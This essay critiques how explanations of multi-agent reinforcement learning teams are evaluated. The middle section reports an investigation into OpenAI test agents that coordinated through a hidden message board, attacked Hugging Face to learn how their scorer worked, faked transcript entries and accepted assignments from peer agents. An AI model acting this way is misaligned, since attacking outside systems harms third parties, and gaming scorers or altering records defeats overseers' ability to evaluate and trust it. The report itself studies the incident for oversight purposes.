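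The display could show only the flights that matter to flight 17, starting with the other 39. But flight 17 will now reach its next sector an hour late and may crowd other flights there. If each of the 39 shares its other sectors with 20 more flights, up to 780 flights are two steps away. Showing only the 39 hides these knock-on effects, but adding more distant flights soon makes the display unreadable.

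The display could instead group similar flights:

| | Delayed | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Short flights | 8 | 12 |
| Long flights | 2 | 18 |

"The plan mostly delays short flights" is a fair summary of this table, but using it to predict that every short flight will be late and every long one on time gives 14 errors, compared with ten for predicting that every flight will be on time.

An average is shorter still. The average delay is 15 minutes, but no flight is 15 minutes late.

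Finally, the controller could look at a sample of days. If the agents do something drastic on one day in 100, a random sample of 20 days would miss it 82% of the time. Picking the most dramatic days, similar to how HIGHLIGHTS picks clips, would catch it more often but make it look more common than it is.

The right choice depends on the question. A count is enough for a planner who wants to know whether the sector will exceed its capacity, but an airline asking about flight 17 learns almost nothing from it.

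### When an average is enough

Some populations already learn from averages. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) models each agent as interacting with the average effect of the population or of its neighbors, instead of with every other agent separately. Roughly, the value Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) becomes Q(s, aᵢ, ā), where aᵢ is the agent's own action and ā is the average of the others' actions.

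With 100 agents and five actions each, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ joint actions. An agent that considers only how many of the other 99 chose each action has about 4.4 million cases. If it counts the choices of only ten neighbors, it has 1,001.

An average should explain an agent like this faithfully. The agent can't respond to which neighbor did what, except through what the state shows, so a chart of its action against the share of neighbors turning left would omit little that affects its choice.

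Averaging the population's behavior is riskier. If half of the agents always turn left and half always turn right, the average is the same as if every agent tossed a coin. But an observer who knows which agent is which can predict every move in the first population and can only guess in the second.

Some useful averages have no name. In *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026), rewards and dynamics depend on the population only through a short summary that the system has to learn. Learning it improved reward predictions and the resulting policies. People can understand a summary such as "the share of cars on each road", but a learned summary is a few numbers that somebody still has to interpret.

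*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) argues that methods for summarizing long-term behavior take too much computation for anything beyond small, single-agent settings. That claim is too strong, given the 19 warehouse robots, but there are obstacles besides computing time. With only four warehouse robots, one answer consisted entirely of "may" conditions. Copying each agent into its own decision tree would give a reader hundreds of trees. None of the user studies described so far asked people to predict a population of hundreds.

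### Twelve hundred agents that wrote to each other

The July agents were language models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of tasks about exploiting software vulnerabilities. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant it to work alone, but agents found a way to leave each other messages. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

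For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI let them study the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do.

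This is much richer evidence than most trained teams provide. Researchers had to watch where the purple agent in Cleanup moved to guess what it was signaling, whereas one of the July agents wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

But nobody could read all the messages and transcripts. At ten seconds each, one person could read the roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files in about 175 hours, but METR found them hard to understand without knowing from the transcripts what the writer was doing at the time. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). Even at one million each, they would take a person more than 30 working years to read.

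### How the investigators read the record

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by searching for any agent that had accessed the message board.

To check the larger set, an AI system took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more. METR concludes that agents in the set produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. One miss in 100 is also compatible with a share of about 95%, but the larger set is still a far better sample than the first.

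OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis covers only those that used the board. It can't show how the rest differed, or whether they would have behaved the same way if they had found the board.

Like the decentralized robots' logs, the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent saw a clock and estimated the times in between. They tested this method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, though the largest was about nine hours. For the early parts of some transcripts, they also used the time of the agent's first post on the message board.

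GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behavior, one at a time, and rated each example it found from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the top-rated examples and some random ones and wrote reports. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

The investigators sorted messages by topic and counted how many were sent each hour to see what the population was doing. An AI system proposed 56 kinds of work, which they merged into broader groups. They combined two of these groups because the classifier couldn't reliably tell them apart.

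The investigators also tried to find the messages that mattered most. A model rated how much each message had changed what its reader did, and they squared the rating, so a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. At one point on July 11, Hugging Face was the subject of a little over half of all communication, but about 90% of the communication rated very important.

This measures influence, as the methods in the previous section do, but the evidence is weaker. A model judged from the transcript that a message had changed the receiving agent's plans, and nobody reran that agent without the message to check. The investigators couldn't have done so for most agents, because OpenAI had closed off access to the main model involved.

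### Why the agents joined

METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. Many tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents wanted a way to pass anyway. They wrongly assumed the scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating.

The numbers behind this come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system tagged each one with every motive it found:

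| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The tags hardly separate the two main explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both. The average agent had between three and four motives. The conclusion therefore rests more on a second pass, in which the system picked one primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. The investigators say these two were often hard to tell apart and that there wasn't time to check the tags carefully.

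Some better evidence supports the scorer explanation. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little use for a solution. Activity also fell after the search found little about the scorer. But a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, so activity could have fallen regardless of what they wanted.

OpenAI's technical report instead describes the agents' actions as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations" and mentions that agents expected Hugging Face to host relevant solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since deceiving the scorer is one way of trying to pass, but they would lead an observer to make different predictions. Once it learns that no solution exists, an agent that wants one should lose interest, while an agent that wants to deceive the scorer should keep going.

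METR also attributes the joining partly to a general inclination to help "peers", though only 21 of the 100 agents had that tag. Stronger evidence of this inclination is that, elsewhere in the record, agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help others.

All of this also assumes that the agents' written reasoning reflects what drove their actions, but a model can write down a reason that had no effect on what it did. A contained simulation could test this by telling some copies of a model exactly how the scorer works and comparing how many of them still join with how many of the other copies do.

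### How sure the investigators were

The investigators were fairly sure about what happened and much less sure about why. METR writes that its AI analysts had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators found these errors late and expect there are others. The AI analysts also produced well over a thousand pages, which was too much to check.

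Bias may be a bigger problem than random error. GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, although they saw no specific sign of this.

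Agents had also faked part of the transcript in at least 96 cases, or about 7%. All the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests and easy to spot. More careful fakes would have been harder to find, and the search missed some that the investigators already knew about.

Several headline numbers also depend on definitions. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. The figure of 700 attackers includes agents that did no more than take steps clearly useful to the attack, such as looking for credentials.

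Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Someone who always guessed that an agent would join would therefore be right more than nine times in ten without understanding any agent's reasons. A better test of the explanations would be whether they help people identify the few that didn't join. The investigators describe one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, but they don't report trying to predict which agents would stay away.

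### Had these agents trained as a team?

The description fits the July agents only loosely. About 95% of them were copies of one internal research model, so they resembled the five copies in OpenAI Five more than a mixed team. But OpenAI Five's copies played for a shared reward, while each July agent had its own task.

The main model had some relevant training, which OpenAI says was meant to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other things. An unintended message board existed during this training. Agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes in May, so the model may have practiced this by accident. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training to collaborate could explain why agents accepted each other's assignments, but examining that explanation was outside the scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI.

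### Which agent caused the failure?

Companies also build teams of language-model agents deliberately, and when such a team fails, its developers want to know which agent went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 such teams, labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive mistake, and tested three ways of using a language model to identify both.

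The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Although the logs were in plain language, the task was hard even for o1 and DeepSeek R1, which were leading reasoning models at the time.

Those figures are from May 2025, so they are a poor guide to what today's much stronger models can do. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model teams, cites at least ten later papers on tracing failures, including new benchmarks. The 2025 scores measure how well models trace failures, but not whether people can do it or whether the answers help developers fix anything.

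The July record shows why the question may not have a single answer. A reader who traced the attack back through the messages would arrive at the agent that started the main message board. But another board, which that agent didn't know about, had appeared about five hours earlier, and the others might have gathered there if the founder of the main board had never run. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, several hours apart, and only the second one's idea caught on. A label naming one responsible agent would be accurate about who acted first but could be wrong about what would have prevented the attack.

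## What the user studies measured

Three papers on trained teams of agents tested how well people answered questions after reading an explanation. In all three, people scored higher with the new explanation than with an older or simpler one. None of the studies included people who read no explanation, and readers could work out most of the answers from the explanation itself. The studies show that some explanations are easier to use than others, but not whether any explanation helps people predict what a team will do.

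### The studies side by side

The table sets the three search-and-rescue papers beside the MEASE study and two studies of single agents. Scores for the new explanation come first.

| Study | People | Agents | Compared with | What people did | Scores | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggess and colleagues, 2022, chart | 116 | 3 | Animation of the same path | Said which robots do a task | 1.8 and 0.9 of 2 | Higher on 1 of 7 qualities |
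| Boggess and colleagues, 2022, filtered answers | 116 | 3 | Unfiltered answers | Applied a sentence to a map | 5.2 and 2.3 of 6 | Higher on 7 of 7 |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2023 | 88 | 3 in the sample | First failure only | Judged a new plan | 3.1 and 0.6 of 4 | Higher on 4 of 7 (two doubtful) |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2025, summaries | 20 | Not stated | Separate chart for each robot | Said who does what, and in what order | 4.25 and 3.1 of 6 | Higher on 1 of 7 |
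| Boggess and colleagues, 2025, answers | 21 | 4 | Separate answers, merged | Applied an answer to a map or list | Higher on all three question types | Higher on 7 of 7 |
| Wai and colleagues, 2026 | 31 | 4 | Same clips, unexplained (no scores given) | Rated explanations | None | Medians of 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5 |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2019 | 124 | 1 | No explanation | Predicted the next attack | Mixed | None compared |
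| Towers and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 1 | Each other | Picked the agent's goal | 22.5% to 53.0% (guessing: 25%) | Did not track accuracy |

Only the study by Anderson and colleagues both included a group that saw no explanations and scored participants' predictions against what the agent actually did, but it used a single agent. The MIXRTs and EMAI studies involved teams of agents but collected only participants' opinions.

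User studies are uncommon in explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières found them in 55 of 238 papers (23%), and a 2024 review by Milani and colleagues, cited by Towers and colleagues, found them in 16 of 74 (22%). Across explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a share of 0.7%, or 128 of 18,254 papers. That figure is probably too low, because it comes from a search for particular phrases, such as "user experiments", which only 253 papers contained. The search would have missed studies described in other words. But a paper can count as having a user study even if it only collected opinions, which Gyevnar and Towers describe as common practice.

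*XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgment can reward persuasive explanations, since people tend to favor simple ones, and that user studies are slow and expensive. It computes fidelity and stability instead. The concern about persuasion is a good objection to studies that ask people to rate explanations, but a weaker one to studies that ask them to predict what the agents will do. If predictions are scored against the team's actual behavior, a persuasive but false explanation lowers people's scores.

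### The missing group

If people score 5 with one explanation and 2 with another, the first may have helped them, the second may have confused them, or both. Testing a group with no explanation would distinguish these cases. In the 2022 study, for example, people saw a map and the sentence about when robot III rescues victim A. Someone who saw only the map might reasonably guess that a robot next to a victim will rescue it, and might be right most of the time.

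In Anderson and colleagues' study, the people who were given no explanation made the best predictions at three of the 14 decisions.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation group in every study, partly to check whether people's answers are biased. They suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could sometimes serve instead. The goal study by Towers and colleagues included such a description but lacked a no-explanation group, so they compared scores with the 25% expected from random guessing.

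Participants who read only the agent's next action favored some goals over others. In 400 answers, they chose "survive" 144 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times, although each was correct 100 times. When the goal was survival, they were right 46.5% of the time, much more often than for the other goals. The researchers suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots. Including a group that saw no explanation would have shown how much of the 46.5% came from that preference.

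### A baseline below guessing

Without such a group, the best available reference point is random choice. Here it is for the three comparisons where the sample questions show how many options people had, assuming the other questions had the same format:

| Comparison | Random choice | Comparison explanation | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, chart | 0.3 of 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2022, filtered answers | 2.3 of 6 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
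| 2023, plans | 1.3 of 4 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

Of the three baselines, the animation seems to have taught people something and the unfiltered answers nothing. People given the 2023 baseline scored worse than guessing, and chance can't explain the gap. If 88 people each guessed "yes", "no" or "not sure" on four questions, their average number of correct answers would almost always fall between 1.1 and 1.5.

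The main reason, as Boggess and colleagues acknowledge, is that the baseline left out facts that the questions needed.

A score of 0.6 could still mean either that the baseline left people uninformed or that it misled them. People would average 0.6 if they recognized that they lacked information, answered "not sure" 70% of the time and guessed at random between "yes" and "no" otherwise. They would also average 0.6 if they never chose "not sure" and confidently gave the wrong answer 85% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often people chose each option.

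The scoring also seems to count "not sure" as an error, since it is presumably never the correct answer. A person who knew nothing would score higher by guessing "yes" or "no", which gives 2 of 4 on average. The new explanations scored 1.1 points above that guessing average and 2.5 points above the baseline. Neither figure is the gain over no explanation, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the comparison chosen.

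### Reading the explanation or predicting the team

Most of the questions in the search-and-rescue papers ask people to answer "based on the explanation", so they test comprehension. A few also change the situation. In both the 2022 and 2025 studies of answers, four of the 12 questions are "why not" questions about a second map, and all eight questions in the 2023 study ask about a new plan. The right answer to these still comes from applying the explanation correctly.

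That is a useful skill, but it is only half of prediction. Readers of the 2022 filtered answers were right about 87% of the time. Suppose they kept that rate on yes-or-no questions about what the team really does, and that their mistakes had nothing to do with the explanation's mistakes:

| How often the explanation matches the team | Comprehension score | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 87% |
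| 80% | 87% | 72% |
| 60% | 87% | 57% |
| 50% | 87% | 50% |

The comprehension score is the same in every row. (In the second row, readers are right when they apply a true explanation correctly, 0.87 × 0.8, or when their own mistake cancels the explanation's, 0.13 × 0.2.)

Fidelity tests of the kind *XRL-Bench* favors measure whether an explanation is accurate, and comprehension questions measure whether readers understand it. In principle, researchers could combine the two results without running a prediction test, but the explanation's errors and the readers' errors are unlikely to be independent. An explanation of a robot team probably fails most often in unusual situations, and readers may also be most likely to misapply it there.

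### Checking the statistics

For the 2022 study, Boggess and colleagues report paired t-tests with 462 degrees of freedom for the charts and 1,390 for the answers. Degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind a test. A paired test compares each person with themselves, so the study's 116 participants should give 115 degrees of freedom.

The printed degrees of freedom match the number of individual responses. The 116 participants answered two questions about each of two summaries, which makes 464 responses, and 464 − 2 = 462. They answered six questions about each of two kinds of answers, which makes 1,392 responses, and 1,392 − 2 = 1,390. The tests therefore seem to treat every response as if it came from a different person. Recalculating the second test this way from the rounded averages gives t = 21.5, close to the printed 21.1. The same calculation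 for the charts gives about 12, while the printed value is 15.8, a gap too large for rounding to explain.

Counting answers this way overstates the certainty because one person's answers tend to be alike. Someone who misunderstands what "detect" means may get all six questions wrong, and the test counts that one misunderstanding six times. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.3, six answers carry about as much information as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 independent ones, so 696 answers are equivalent to about 278. A proper paired test would recover some of the lost precision, because people who are careless in one trial are often careless in the other, and comparing them with themselves cancels this out.

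The conclusion still holds. The standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores can be at most the sum of the two printed standard deviations, which is 1.0 for the charts and 2.7 for the answers. Even at those maximums, 116 people would give a t of 9.7 for the charts and 11.6 for the answers, and about 2 is enough for significance.

One of those standard deviations is odd, though, because an average of 1.8 out of 2 can have a standard deviation of 0.6 only if nearly everyone got both questions right or both wrong. The paper may have printed the two deviations in the wrong order, which wouldn't affect the worst case.

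The later papers report the right degrees of freedom for their score tests (87 for 88 people, 19 for 20 and 20 for 21). The 2023 paper lists four rated qualities as significantly better, but two of them, understanding and detail, have a test statistic of Z = −1.6. That gives a p-value of about 0.11, or 0.055 in a one-directional test. The paper reports p ≤ 0.05 for understanding and p ≤ 0.01 for detail. The first might just hold if the test was one-directional and Z was rounded, but the second can't.

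The 2022 chart and the 2025 summaries each did significantly better than the alternative on only one of seven qualities, completeness. Even if an explanation is no better than its alternative, seven independent tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result, and neither paper mentions correcting for this. A fluke is less likely because both results were for completeness, but I wouldn't put much weight on either.

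### When people like what doesn't help them

Scores improved in all five comparisons in the search-and-rescue papers, but every rating improved in only two. A researcher who collected only ratings in 2022 would have concluded that the chart and the animation were about equally good.

The MEASE ratings are hard to interpret. People in the 2022 study rated the animation about 4 out of 5 for helping them understand the robots, but they answered fewer than half of the questions correctly with it. The median ratings for MEASE were similar, at 3.8 to 4.0. The studies worded their statements differently, so the comparison is loose, but the ratings alone can't rule out that people would also get most questions wrong with MEASE.

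None of the search-and-rescue papers reports how confident people were in each answer. Towers and colleagues did ask, in their study of Ms. Pac-Man agents with four possible goals. Each explanation received 400 answers, and the "confident" columns combine "confident" and "very confident":

| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers that were confident | Correct when confident | Rated help with understanding (of 5) |
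|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence giving the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

For the bottom three, confident answers were hardly more accurate than less confident ones. The forecast of rewards was the second most accurate explanation, but people liked it least. The best participant answered nine of the 16 questions correctly.

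The influence map is the most worrying case, because for each of the four goals, the answer its users picked most often was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that such a map works only if what people think matters for a goal matches what the network relies on. A map can presumably describe the network accurately and still mislead people who read it as they would a human player's attention.

They also write that two 2023 studies of single agents, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, found the same mix of poor performance and high confidence. In their own study, each person answered only four questions per explanation, there were no attention checks after the introductory questions, and several participants said they were confused. Confusion should have made people less confident, though, so it doesn't explain the main finding.

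### A study that would settle it

The search-and-rescue team is a convenient test case. Researchers could choose 20 starting positions that appear in none of the runs used to produce the explanations, then run the trained team 200 times from each. The team's behavior in these new runs would be the answer key.

Since the team acts partly at random, people should give percentages instead of a single answer. The Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), would then measure both accuracy and confidence, with lower scores better. If the team rescues the victim first in 70% of runs from some position, forecasts do this well on average:

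| Forecast that the rescue comes first | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

Someone who is certain and usually right scores worse on this measure than someone who admits to having no idea. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21, so the researchers should report that limit alongside participants' scores.

Four groups of people would take part:

- One sees only the map and the rules of the mission.
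- One watches recordings of the team for as long as the others spend reading.
- One reads a simpler explanation, such as a separate chart for each robot.
- One reads the explanation under test.

Each group needs different people, because nobody can forget an explanation they have already read. The recordings group matters because an operator could watch the team instead of reading an explanation. Some questions should use positions where looking at each robot's most likely action separately gives the wrong picture of the team, because team explanations are meant for these cases.

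The study would need about 63 people per group, or roughly 250 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in a percentage score between two groups, assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. That is twice as many people as in the largest study in the first table. The researchers would have to redo this calculation for Brier scores after a small pilot. The analysis should treat people, not answers, as the units.

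The user studies whose team size is known used teams of at most four agents, while the explanation programs handle up to 19. A separate test of larger teams could show each person teams of three, nine and 19, but the questions would have to be comparable across team sizes. "Which robots will rescue the victim?" has seven possible answers for a team of three and 524,287 for a team of 19, but "Will the fire be out before the rescue?" has two for a team of any size.

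The study would also need experts. The search-and-rescue studies recruited participants through university mailing lists, and the average age in the 2023 and 2025 studies was between 22 and 24. A warehouse supervisor or rescue coordinator already has expectations about how teams divide work. Those expectations could make the explanation unnecessary, or they could mislead the expert about robots that divide work differently. Recruiting 63 supervisors per group is probably unrealistic, so a smaller expert study with more questions per person would have to run alongside the main one.

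Finally, people could work with the team instead of only predicting what it will do. Gyevnar and Towers consider this use of explanations underdeveloped. They propose measuring how much the humans and agents accomplish together and how often they conflict, for example by attempting the same task or blocking each other's way. They cite a 2020 study by Puri and colleagues that measured how well people solved chess puzzles with the help of an assistant that gave explanations. In the rescue mission, each participant could control one ground robot. Gyevnar and Towers warn that people can finish such a mission without understanding their teammates, so the result would again mean little without a comparison group that reads no explanations.

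If people who read the explanation forecast better than people who saw only the map, but no better than people who watched recordings, the explanation is informative, but an operator could learn as much by watching recordings. If readers do better with three robots but not with 19, the programs can cover more robots than readers can follow.
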